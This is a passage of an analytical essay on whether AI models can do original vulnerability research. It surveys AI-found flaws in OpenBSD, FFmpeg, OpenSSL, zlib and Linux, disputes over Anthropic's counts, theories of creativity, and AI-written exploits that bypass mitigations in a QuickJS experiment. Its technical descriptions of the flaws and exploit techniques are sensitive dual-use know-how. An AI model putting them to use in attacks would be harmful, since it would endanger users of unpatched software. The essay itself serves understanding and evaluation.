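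The supply of routine work may not last. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group guesses in *vulns and llms* that well-resourced projects could remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. If they do, the remaining vulnerabilities will be a better test of originality than the current backlog.

### The forecast since March 2026

Ptacek predicted that agents would drastically change exploit development "within the next few months". A commenter on LWN objected that he offered little evidence and that an Anthropic employee was a poor source of objective data about Anthropic's models. Later evidence from software maintainers, who have no product to promote, mostly supports his prediction. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, said in August that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in the past month.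 About three-quarters contained something worth examining. PostgreSQL, a major database, released its 2026 version two months late, and Willison attributes the delay mainly to AI-reported flaws.

Ptacek also expected Chinese open-weight models to match the capabilities of the time within nine months. Anthropic tested this in September on 100 exploit-building tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Carlini's results, never gained full control of a program's execution, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. By that measure, open-weight models took six months to catch up with Opus 4.6, though the test was Anthropic's own and the success rates were low.

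His boldest prediction, that agents will supplant most human researchers, is still unproven. ISRG doubts that human researchers would now do better than models at reducing the flaws in a body of code, but this is a judgement it hasn't backed with measurements. Counting reports can't settle the question either, because a count doesn't show how much the person running the model contributed. In September the security firm Calif demonstrated a worm that spreads between phones through WeChat calls, even if nobody answers. Working with AI, its team found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Calif said that AI could already do most of this work, and that its own people had decided what to target and how to test it safely.

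## The case that AI can produce original work

Thomas Ptacek's forecast requires AI only to do routine work well. Others think AI can also produce original ideas. Their main example in hacking comes from James Kettle, who says a system he built has produced desync techniques he hadn't thought of. Risky Business concluded from its interview with him that AI can do "genuinely novel security research", though not from a single prompt.

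Some other enthusiasts claim less than they first appear to. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron write that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication". They expect AI to excel eventually in speed, scale and scope as well. But a sophisticated attack can use only known methods. One of their examples is a criminal who had Claude break into networks, choose which data to steal and work out how much money to demand, all of which human extortionists also do. They also speculate that AI will free vulnerability researchers for "problems that require human creativity".

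In *On LLMs and vuln research*, the blogger devansh credits language models with "cutting-edge, elite level" research. The post's evidence is that models find complex flaws in difficult code with almost no false alarms, which again shows skill more than originality. The wider case for originality therefore depends on how people come up with new ideas and whether anything prevents a model from doing the same.

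### People recombine too

Sceptics say that a language model only recombines what people have written. The usual reply is that people mostly do the same, as in the Rails attack and the stack overflow.

Research on creativity gives this reply some support. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, the psychologist Simonton (2022) describes mathematical models that treat new ideas as partly random combinations of existing ones. He reports that they predict the course of creative careers and the pattern of multiple discoveries, in which several people independently find the same thing. We should expect multiple discoveries if many people are combining the same available ideas, but not if each discovery needs a unique mind. Simonton is the leading advocate of the theory behind these models, so his view of how well they perform isn't neutral.

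A mathematical result from August 2026 shows how far recombining existing ideas can go. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group, a kind of algebraic structure, can be approximated in a particular way by simpler groups. Astra, an OpenAI language model then in development, produced a proof that at least one group can't. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he and his colleagues traced the key step to ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

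On the four-level scale of novelty, a similar result in hacking would be a new combination. The example counts against the claim that recombining can't be creative, but it doesn't show that a model could open up a new class of vulnerability. And if nearly all invention is recombination, the reply that people and models both recombine doesn't show which does it better. That depends on which ingredients each has, how many combinations each can try, and how well each picks the promising ones.

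### Breadth and cheap repetition

Models have a clear advantage in breadth of knowledge. A person can take years to master one specialism, such as the memory layouts of font libraries, and an attack that needs details from two specialisms requires either someone who knows both or two experts who talk to each other. A frontier model's training data includes text about all of them. Simonton lists "remote association", the linking of distant ideas, among the processes researchers have proposed as sources of creativity.

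But a model won't necessarily connect two facts it has learned. Kettle found that giving a model more context can make it less creative, because the extra material ties it to known techniques. A model's broad knowledge may therefore help only when someone finds a way to keep it from returning to the best-known methods.

Models can also try ideas that are unlikely to work. Suppose each of a hundred ideas has a 1% chance of working and takes a week to test. A researcher testing them one at a time would need about two years to expect one success, so a sensible researcher wouldn't start. A hundred agents could test them all at once. In July 2026 Anthropic announced cryptographic weaknesses that its Claude Mythos Preview had found. Willison (2026) notes that the company spent $100,000 on the search and told the model in its prompts that it was "not looking for low hanging fruit".

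Making many attempts works best where a program can check the results, since sorting a hundred long shots by hand would take up much of the time saved. The attempts also have to differ. Duplicate reports sent to the Linux kernel's security list suggest that models often find the same flaws, so the thousandth attempt may add very little to the first hundred.

### Barriers that have moved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had only found existing papers that he didn't know about. Ten months later OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, including the one about groups. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called the results "big news".

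AI has repeatedly overcome apparent limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high-school mathematics still challenged AI systems in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant for top experts. In hacking, finding flaws without a description looked like a barrier in 2024, until later models found hundreds. Devansh remembers people insisting that language models would plateau because they only predict the next word, and considers that argument settled.

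Advocates conclude that no one has yet identified a barrier that progress hasn't moved. This is a good reason to doubt claims that AI will never do something, but weak evidence about when it will, since a trend can stop. Most of the barriers that fell were also about difficulty, and finding more and harder bugs wouldn't answer the Root Evidence author's doubt about whether AI can invent entirely new attack techniques. But in the essay's argument from history, the author doesn't identify any step in inventing a technique that a model couldn't take.

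### Original results in mathematics

Mathematics has the best-documented original work by AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a set of 68 Erdős problems, all unsolved in August 2026, that Bloom chose because a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17, many of them through OpenAI's release that month of over 700 proofs. Much of OpenAI's work still awaits independent checking. None of OpenAI's ten August results had been peer reviewed when SiliconANGLE described them, and The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the manuscripts for which it had no formal proof. The published successes also don't show how often the models fail. OpenAI has admitted to trying other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that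 it hasn't disclosed how many. Results on Epoch's fixed set of problems include the failures. In the paper that introduced the set, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) allowed each model $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3%.

These results are an imperfect guide to hacking because a program can check the proofs. Epoch states each problem in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step, so the model starts with an exact question and can keep trying until the checker accepts an answer. Running an exploit against a single target provides a similar check. But nobody can write an exact test in advance for an attack technique that nobody has imagined, and a technique has to work on many systems that behave differently. Hackers also often have to find the question themselves, for example by recognizing that strange server errors are more than a glitch.

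A successful check doesn't prove originality in mathematics or hacking. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says that Astra's result on packing balls in high-dimensional space depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as new. Mathematicians could trace it because they publish their methods. If a model reinvented a hacker's secret method, the hacker might never find out, and outsiders couldn't know that the method wasn't new.

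### Whether search can be creative

If an AI system found a new attack technique by trying thousands of ideas, some people would call this creative, and others would say the computer had merely searched. They could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree, because they define creativity differently.

Under some definitions, creativity depends only on the product. The psychologist Teresa Amabile holds that judges shouldn't need to know where a product came from, provided they find it novel for its field and appropriate to the task. By this standard, a new attack technique is creative whether a person, a model or a random process produced it.

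The other group also sets conditions on the process. The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful picture. The picture is new and valuable, but Gaut says the person hasn't been creative, because it was pure luck. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, a preprint on creativity and AI, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call the requirement behind this example the "intentional agency condition", which says that creators must act on goals they consciously hold. Its defenders add that calling someone creative praises them, and that nobody deserves praise for something they weren't responsible for.

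Gaut also requires "flair", which rules out mechanical search. His example, as computationalphilosopher recounts in *AI Creativity*, is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching through possible moves and choosing the best. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo is a harder case because Go has too many possible moves for a program to search them all, so AlphaGo had to concentrate on some and ignore the rest. In *Can AI create with flair*, Helliwell argues that skill could replace the understanding Gaut requires, and that a system can have skill without understanding. If she is right, a system like AlphaGo might have flair without understanding what it is doing.

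The psychologist Donald Campbell reached nearly the opposite view of search in 1960. He proposed that creative thought itself works by producing many "blind" variations and keeping the ones that succeed. Blind doesn't mean random. As Simonton explains it, a variation is blind to the extent that its creator doesn't know in advance whether it will work, so even a systematic search can qualify. Simonton expresses this as a formula for how creative an idea is for the person who has it:

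*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is the probability that the idea comes to the person straight away, *u* is how useful it proves to be, and *v* is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. Each runs from 0 to 1. In one of Simonton's examples, an unlikely idea (*p* = 0.1) turns out to be very useful (*u* = 0.9) after the creator had only a hunch that it would work (*v* = 0.5), which gives a creativity score of about 0.41. By comparison, a penetration tester who tries SQL injection on an old login form is using an obvious idea (say *p* = 0.9) with good reason to expect success (*v* = 0.8), so even a complete success (*u* = 1) scores only 0.02.

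The formula defines creativity partly as not knowing the result in advance. Someone who already knew which idea would work would not need to search and would only be applying existing expertise. Under this definition, the fact that an AI system "merely searched" does not count against its creativity.

Gabora (2013) objects to Campbell's theory on the grounds that each sketch in an artist's series changes the standard by which the artist judges the next. The sketches therefore aren't a set of separate candidates from which the artist selects the best. Her objection suggests that creativity depends on what the searcher learns along the way as well as on the search itself.

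Pearson and colleagues look for a position between the two groups of definitions. They propose that creativity is an *ability* to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. Conscious intention is good evidence of that ability, but so is a record of repeated success, or a system's capacity to change course when it meets an obstacle. They defend this definition partly by appeal to current usage, counting how often the phrase "creative AI" appears in books and news. That evidence is weak because, as they concede, some of the writers may have been denying that creative AI exists. The definition is still useful, because an experiment can test for a repeatable ability.

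### A fuzzer, an agent and a researcher

Suppose a fuzzer sends ten million random files to the photo viewer, and one with an overlong title makes it crash. Judged by its product, the fuzzer's discovery is useful but not very original, since it is another buffer overflow. Gaut would exclude it as luck or mechanical search. Strangely, Simonton's formula ranks the random file above the expert's well-founded guess. Any particular file was very improbable and the fuzzer had no information about which would work, so *p* and *v* are close to 0 and a fully successful file scores close to 1. But Simonton defined these quantities for ideas in a person's head, and a fuzzer has no expectations about its results.

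Pearson and colleagues handle this case better by comparing purely random production to a monkey at a typewriter, which may eventually type a good poem but has no ability to write poetry. Many real fuzzers are less random. AFL, for example, keeps the inputs that reach new parts of a program and changes them further. This gives it a dependable ability to find crashes, though someone else still has to recognise when a crash reveals more than a familiar mistake.

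An agent that someone runs a thousand times is harder to classify. If each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a new attack technique, a single run will almost certainly fail, but a batch of a thousand has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If a second and a third batch also produce new techniques, luck is no longer a good explanation. The agent, the harness and the automatic check together have a repeatable ability, even though no single run is reliable. The agent also resembles AlphaGo more than Deep Blue, because its training makes some guesses far more likely than others and it can change its approach when a server rejects a request.

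Gaut could reply that the agent still has no conscious intentions, and that the credit belongs to the person who ran it. Pearson and colleagues answer that the people who build and prompt large models usually can't foresee what they will produce. They allow that this may not hold for small models that one person develops and prompts. A researcher who builds a harness around his own method, as Kettle did, falls between these cases. He decided where and how to look for the technique, even if he didn't foresee it, so some of the creativity is plausibly his.

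The third case is a human researcher who spends a year testing 50 ideas and publishes the one that works. Most people would call her creative despite the 49 failures. Failing this often may be normal. Simonton's "equal-odds rule" holds that a creator's success rate doesn't depend on how many attempts they make, so the people with the most successes also tend to have the most failures. Several studies have challenged the rule, but it is widely accepted that creative people fail a lot. If discarding many ideas disqualifies the agent, it counts against the researcher too.

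Gabora gives a better reason for treating the two differently. The researcher's thirtieth idea may exist only because of what went wrong with the twelfth. None of a thousand separate runs builds on the others' results, so they may repeat the same mistakes. But much of this objection wouldn't apply to an agent that records its surprising results and uses them to form its next guesses.

The answer to Bugcrowd's question about replicating creativity also depends on the definition of creativity. A hacker who thinks creativity requires conscious intention could accept every new technique an AI system finds and still answer no.

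## Finding unknown vulnerabilities

An AI system that finds a zero-day can't have copied the answer from a published description, but the flaw may still be of a very familiar kind. The number of zero-days found therefore matters less for judging originality than what the flaws were, how the models found them and how much of the idea people had supplied.

### Carlini's procedure

Nicholas Carlini's team at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated computer containing the latest version of an open-source program, along with ordinary debugging tools and fuzzers. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues write in their February 2026 post that they gave the model no special instructions for using the tools and no specialist knowledge about finding vulnerabilities.

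The team used the same procedure for Claude Mythos Preview, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail. The model first rates each of a program's source files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. The researchers then start one agent per file, beginning with the most promising. Each agent reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess, and reports either that it found nothing or an input that triggers a flaw. A final agent reads each report and decides whether the flaw is real and interesting, which removes flaws that would affect one user in a million.

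People therefore supplied very little expertise, but two of their choices shaped the results. The researchers gave each agent a different file, which stopped hundreds of agents from finding the same bug, so some of the variety in the search came from people. They also looked mainly for memory corruption, because existing tools can detect it automatically. Human researchers, at first Anthropic's own and later outsiders too, checked the findings before reporting them. By February they had validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities.

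### How the models reached their findings

Carlini and colleagues describe three of the 500 vulnerabilities. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files, Claude tried fuzzing and then reading the code. Neither worked, so it read the project's change history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. In OpenSC, a smart-card tool, the same two approaches failed, so Claude searched for functions that programmers often misuse. It found code that joined several pieces of text in a space that might be too small for them.

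Human researchers use both methods, and both flaws are new instances of known bug classes. Claude switched methods after failing, which a fixed scanner wouldn't have done, but the new method was also standard.

The third flaw, in a GIF library called CGIF, took more insight to find. CGIF set aside memory on the assumption that compressed data would always be smaller than the original. GIF compression builds a dictionary of repeated sequences, and when the dictionary fills up, the compressor adds a special code to clear it. Claude worked out that an image could fill the dictionary in a way that made the "compressed" version larger than the original, overflowing the memory. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could run every line and every branch of the code and still miss this.

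Mythos Preview found a similar flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. It marks a position that has no owner with the number 65,535. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so no real slice has that number. But an attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which has the same number as the marker. FFmpeg then treats a position outside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for 16 years, though Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

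These two cases count against the claim that models share designers' blind spots. In both, the programmers relied on something that is true of nearly every file, and the model found the exception. However, the code reflected these assumptions in an amount of reserved memory and a special number. Anthropic chose these examples to show what its models could do, so they may be more impressive than the typical finding.

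### The OpenBSD flaw

The best-documented finding is a vulnerability in the TCP code that Niels Provos added to OpenBSD in 1998. TCP is a networking protocol that numbers the data sent over a connection so that the receiver can acknowledge what has arrived. If bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 arrive, the receiver can acknowledge both ranges, and the sender only has to resend bytes 11 to 14. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps, called holes. When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD shrinks or deletes the holes that the acknowledgement fills, and adds a hole to the end of the list if there is a further gap.

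Mythos Preview found two mistakes in this code. First, OpenBSD checks where an acknowledged range ends but not where it starts. On its own this is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The second mistake matters only if one acknowledgement both deletes the last remaining hole and adds a new one. OpenBSD then tries to attach the new hole to the one it has just deleted, and the computer crashes. This mistake looks harmless too, because that combination seems impossible. The range must start at or before the existing hole to delete it, but must start after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is beyond that hole, to add a new one.

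An integer overflow makes the impossible condition true. TCP sequence numbers run up to about 4.3 billion and then start again from zero. OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result is negative. This works if the numbers are less than 2³¹ (half the full range) apart, as genuine ones always are.

Suppose TCP had only 16 numbers, from 0 to 15, arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock. A number up to seven steps ahead of another would count as later, and a number eight or more steps ahead would count as earlier. If the hole starts at 2 and the highest acknowledged byte is 5, the number 11 is nine steps ahead of 2, so it counts as earlier than the start of the hole. But 11 is six steps ahead of 5, so it also counts as later than the highest acknowledged byte. OpenBSD never checks the start of the range, so an attacker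 can send a number like this and crash the machine.

Each of these mistakes is familiar, so the flaw fits best at the very top of the lowest level, as a new instance. There is a case for placing it one level higher, because the mistakes together do something that none does alone, as in the Rails attack. But the Rails attack combined features that each worked as designed, while this flaw consists of errors in one small piece of code. The difficult part was checking whether a condition that looked impossible could be met. Carlini and colleagues explain the flaw but not the model's reasoning, so it isn't clear whether the model started by looking for a way to satisfy the condition or found the faulty comparison first.

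The run that found the flaw cost under $50. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. As Carlini and colleagues say, the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The procedure spread the agents over many files, so neither figure shows how likely an agent would be to find the flaw if it started from the right file.

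### The dispute over Anthropic's counts

In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and had written exploits for some of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that this claim rests on only 198 manual reviews. Anthropic's contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those reports, and a rating within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these reviews to the unreviewed findings.

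The main problem with the sample is that Anthropic sent the reviewers its most severe findings, so the rest may be worse. The sample's size matters less, because a random sample of 198 would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points. Agreement on severity also doesn't measure originality, because a textbook mistake can be critical.

Tom's Hardware gets two other points wrong. A separate Anthropic test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 projects, not 7,000 pieces of software as the article says. Mythos Preview couldn't exploit its Linux findings from another machine, but it did write exploits for attackers who already had an account on the computer. The article reports that it couldn't exploit any of them.

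Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to judging the work. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched when Anthropic published its claim, so it withheld the details to protect users. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports and exploits, so that outsiders could later check that it had them in April, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. But outsiders couldn't work out a document's contents from its fingerprint, so they couldn't tell whether the hidden flaws were more original than the published ones.

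Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a competing system, made a similar criticism of the earlier figure of 500. In *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, he complained that Anthropic shared little about how severe the flaws were, how it chose its targets or how maintainers responded.

Anthropic also gave no estimate of what its models had missed, though it did report some failures, such as not being able to turn a flaw in virtual-machine software into a working exploit. Researchers searching for unknown flaws can't count those that both they and the model overlook, but a test on known flaws can measure how many a model misses. ZeroPath's *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* describes testing Opus 4.6 on 435 functions known to contain vulnerabilities. The model found between 25.1% and 28.5% of them, depending on the prompt and tools, and in some set-ups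 it reported at least one possibly false flaw in around 60% of the functions. ZeroPath sells software that aims to do better, and an agent that can run a whole program has more information to use than one given a single function. Even so, a model can find hundreds of real flaws and still miss most of the flaws in the code it examines.

AI systems also seem to have missed flaws in curl, a widely used file-transfer program. In August 2026, after other AI systems had reported nothing further, AISLE submitted 29 findings, of which 28 were valid, according to its press release (AISLE, 2026). The company chose to publicise this result, but curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, confirmed in the release that its findings were accurate.

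### What outsiders have confirmed

The findings that outsiders could check have mostly held up. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which its maker, Mozilla, rated high-severity. Anthropic says all 112 bugs it sent to the Firefox project were real. OpenBSD's developers have patched the 27-year-old flaw, and FFmpeg's developers fixed three of the model's other findings in version 8.1. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, now has a public identifier. The flaw let anyone on the internet take over a machine running a certain file-sharing service.

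Progress was slower on Linux. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reported in April that Carlini had identified five vulnerabilities, and that a person still had to check hundreds of possible crashes. One of the five had been in the code since 2003. In Michael Lynch's account of Carlini's talk, *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Carlini said he had never found a remotely exploitable flaw of this kind in Linux himself, and that doing so was "very, very, very hard". His comment is good evidence of the model's skill, but the flaw was a buffer overflow, the same basic mistake as in the photo viewer.

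### OpenSSL and zlib

Other groups have obtained similar results without Anthropic's involvement. Much of the internet's encryption relies on OpenSSL, which its developers had tested for millions of hours of computing time. On 27 January 2026 they fixed twelve newly found vulnerabilities, and OpenSSL's chief technology officer confirmed that AISLE had reported all of them. Three dated from between 1998 and 2000, including one inherited from an earlier program. AISLE's system also wrote the fixes that the maintainers accepted for five of the twelve.

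AISLE writes in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* that people choose the targets and oversee the system but don't look for the vulnerabilities. If so, no person supplied the idea that led to any particular flaw. The flaws were of familiar kinds. TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem* lists buffer overflows, crashes, exhausted memory, a signature function that silently cut off its data, and a weakness in how one encryption mode ran on certain hardware. The most serious was a stack overflow, a type of flaw that hackers were exploiting in the 1990s.

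An OpenAI model was more inventive about how to search for bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library. The security company Trail of Bits was working with OpenAI to find flaws in open-source software, and the project found hundreds of bugs in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits asked the model to find one particular class of bug in zlib without telling it how, according to its *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026).

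Many people had already reviewed the code, so instead of reading it again, GPT-5.5-Cyber built a set of fuzzers for about a dozen entry points into the library. Zlib's existing fuzzer fed random data to the library's file-handling functions. The model's most successful fuzzer put these functions into unusual but valid states that arise only when the operating system temporarily stops accepting data. When another fuzzer produced a crash that was very unlikely to happen in real use, the model noted the reason and moved on.

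Trail of Bits estimates that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks to do this. It calls each of the model's decisions routine, but its engineers were impressed that the model combined so many of them without help. So the model showed some originality in planning the search, but the engineers had named the class of bug before the search began.

Outsiders can't yet judge how many of zlib's recent fixes came from this work. When Trail of Bits published its account in July, it was still keeping its findings private until the maintainers could fix them. In November, zlib 1.4 fixed 14 vulnerabilities, including several buffer overflows and one that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder, according to OpenNET's *В библиотеке zlib 1.4 устранено 14 уязвимостей* (2026). These can't all be credited to GPT-5.5-Cyber. VulnCheck's *zlib 1.2.11 through 1.3.2 Heap Buffer Overflow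 via Stale gzwrite Pointer* credits two other researchers, Ali Firas and Michael Mullins, with an overflow that follows a failed write.

That overflow does show that a recent audit had not found every bug in zlib. 7ASecurity (2026) examined the library in February, reported five vulnerabilities and five ways to strengthen the code, and called it "robust and well-engineered". The overflow was in versions released long before the audit and in the next version released after it.

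### Kernels, drivers, firmware and websites

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (October 2026), Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues at Arizona State University tried agents on a wider range of software, mostly using general models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They found around 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and more than 20 of the bugs now have public identifiers. They also found vulnerabilities in Apple's XNU kernel, Windows drivers, the built-in software of small devices, and websites.

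One of the Linux flaws involved sending a packet over several network connections at once. The kernel makes a copy of the packet for each connection except the last, which gets the original. If another part of the kernel added a connection at the wrong moment, two connections in turn looked like the last, and the kernel used the original again after freeing its memory. Fuzzers had missed this flaw for four years because they concentrate on inputs that reach new code, and triggering it required two pieces of code they had already reached to run at the same time. An agent identified related functions and directed a fuzzer towards them.

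A flaw in XNU was much simpler. A programmer's comment said to reuse a piece of memory if it was large enough, but the code beneath it did the opposite. Bajaj and colleagues call the mistake trivial to spot for anyone who looks at that code and knows what to look for. Yet the flaw shipped in macOS in September 2023 and remained until March 2026. This supports Thomas Ptacek's view that many flaws survive because nobody has had time to look.

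The Windows work gives some evidence about how to get less obvious ideas from a model. When agents went straight to the code, they tended to focus on common patterns, such as how the driver used memory addresses, and sometimes ignored its purpose. Bajaj and colleagues therefore asked the agents to learn the driver's general purpose and guess what might be wrong with it before examining how it worked. The agents' later guesses seemed more abstract, though the researchers report this as an impression, not a measured comparison. Their observation resembles James Kettle's finding that extra context can limit a model to known techniques.

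Most of the agents' guesses about Windows drivers were wrong, and people had to sort through them. On roughly 25 websites, the agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a demonstration. A second set of agents cut the list in half, but many of the remaining reports were false. In one, an agent claimed that a shared application would let one user see another's data, but the site's business rules already allowed both users to see it.

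That example partly supports the prediction that models will struggle most with business logic. But Bajaj and colleagues think agents are well suited to finding such flaws, because they can make guesses specific to one application and test them. Anthropic also claims that Mythos Preview found several ways to log in without permission, but it gave no details because software makers hadn't yet patched any of them. Agents seem able to suggest plausible logic flaws but can't always tell whether the rules they think are broken exist.

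Agents could sometimes correct such errors when they had a way to test them. One agent reported that a Bluetooth device used blank encryption keys. To check findings like this, an agent asked the researchers to buy equipment for recording Bluetooth traffic and recommended specific models. The recorded traffic was not encrypted at all, because the device never ran the code with the blank keys, and the agent withdrew its claim. However, the researchers had pressed it to validate the finding. Without such demands, the agents made many guesses that were hard to confirm.

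### No new bug class

None of the disclosed findings introduced a new class of bug. They include overflows, use of freed memory, faulty comparisons and missing checks, all of which researchers knew about before language models existed. Both Ptacek and those who think AI can't match human creativity would have expected this.

But these searches were very unlikely to discover a new class of bug. For XNU, Bajaj and colleagues paired each part of the system with each bug class on a list, so every agent was looking for a known kind of bug. In another experiment, they gave agents details of earlier bugs in 24 software libraries and asked them to find the same bugs in rewritten versions. Trail of Bits also specified a class in advance. Carlini's request was more open, but his team concentrated on memory corruption. The tools that confirm memory corruption detect only the kinds of error their designers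 anticipated, so an agent that noticed a new kind of bug might have had no automatic way to confirm it.

Human researchers given the same instructions would probably have found much the same kinds of flaws, so the lack of a new class of vulnerability is weak evidence that models couldn't find one. Anthropic's undisclosed findings could include a new class, but that seems unlikely, because the company could have announced it in general terms without putting anybody at risk and had a strong commercial reason to do so.

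## Building exploits and combining flaws

Security researchers often regard building an exploit as more inventive than finding the flaw. A missing length check looks much the same in any program, but an exploit has to suit one flaw, one program and whatever mitigations are running. For the photo viewer, the exploit developer has to arrange memory so that the few bytes the overlong title overwrites hold something useful, then use that overwrite to gain stronger primitives until the program runs the attacker's instructions.

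Constraints can force people to invent new techniques. A developer writing for SentinelOne recalls that a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine was so restrictive that he ended up building exploit primitives nobody had seen before. Calif, whose team built the WeChat worm, describes a full exploit chain against a phone as having dozens of parts, each working only if the previous one did. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) states that exploitation remains difficult for human researchers despite decades of study.

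Thomas Ptacek would call most of this a jigsaw puzzle. Judging between the two views requires checking which parts of a model's exploits were already known.

### Sean Heelan's experiment

Sean Heelan's January 2026 experiment used a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. QuickJS looks up the memory address of an item in a list, then runs the attacker's code to compute the value to write there. If that code shrinks the list, the address may no longer belong to the list, but QuickJS still writes to it. This is a new instance of a known class of bug, the use of freed memory. An agent Heelan had built on Claude Opus 4.5 found the flaw, and no public exploit for it existed.

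He then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit it under increasingly strict conditions. Each model usually got ten runs per task, and the budget for Opus came to about $30 a run. According to his write-up, *Anamnesis*, the agents had ordinary debugging tools but no advice on exploitation or on bypassing particular defences. They produced over 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved all six.

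Both models first turned the flaw into a reusable way of reading and changing QuickJS's memory. In the easiest scenario, they could then overwrite an entry in a table the program uses to find system functions. When Heelan made the table read-only, they targeted function addresses stored elsewhere. When he added a defence that checks where function calls lead, they changed the addresses that functions return to, which it doesn't check. After he protected those addresses too, they went back to function calls and used code that the check on calls didn't cover.

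The hardest scenario combined these protections with a sandbox that stopped QuickJS from starting other programs. Heelan also removed QuickJS's functions for handling files, and asked for an exploit that wrote a given text to a file. This takes several function calls in a row, and the usual way of chaining them depends on changing return addresses. GPT-5.2 used a list of clean-up functions that the system's standard library runs when a program exits. It placed its own entries on the list, so that the library made seven calls in sequence, which together wrote the file. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 including the three other agents that Heelan was running at the same time.

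Heelan reports that Opus 4.5 solved all but two scenarios, but this makes it look weaker than it was, because he tested it on only one of those two. According to *Anamnesis*, he skipped the hardest scenario because Opus had struggled with similar tasks and he wanted to concentrate his budget on GPT-5.2. In the other, Opus failed in all ten runs to write an exploit that worked out every memory address for itself. Heelan adds that ten runs are too few to rank the models.

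None of the exploits broke a mitigation in a new, general way, but GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan, and he couldn't find it written down online. He wouldn't be surprised if CTF players and professional exploit developers already knew it. If they do, the model has reached an undocumented method, and Ptacek's researcher friend considered it an open question whether a model could. The solution would then be new to the model but not to history, or P-creative but not H-creative in Margaret Boden's terms. This evidence is limited, because a web search can't rule out that the method appeared in the training data. Either way, the solution would be a new combination, since attackers already knew they could hijack the clean-up list.

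QuickJS is also at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. Heelan thought the models would probably manage those too, but said that nobody could be sure without trying.

### Browsers and operating systems

Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that when they repeated the experiment as a benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the registers, the small storage slots where the processor holds the values it is working on, but didn't complete the exploit.

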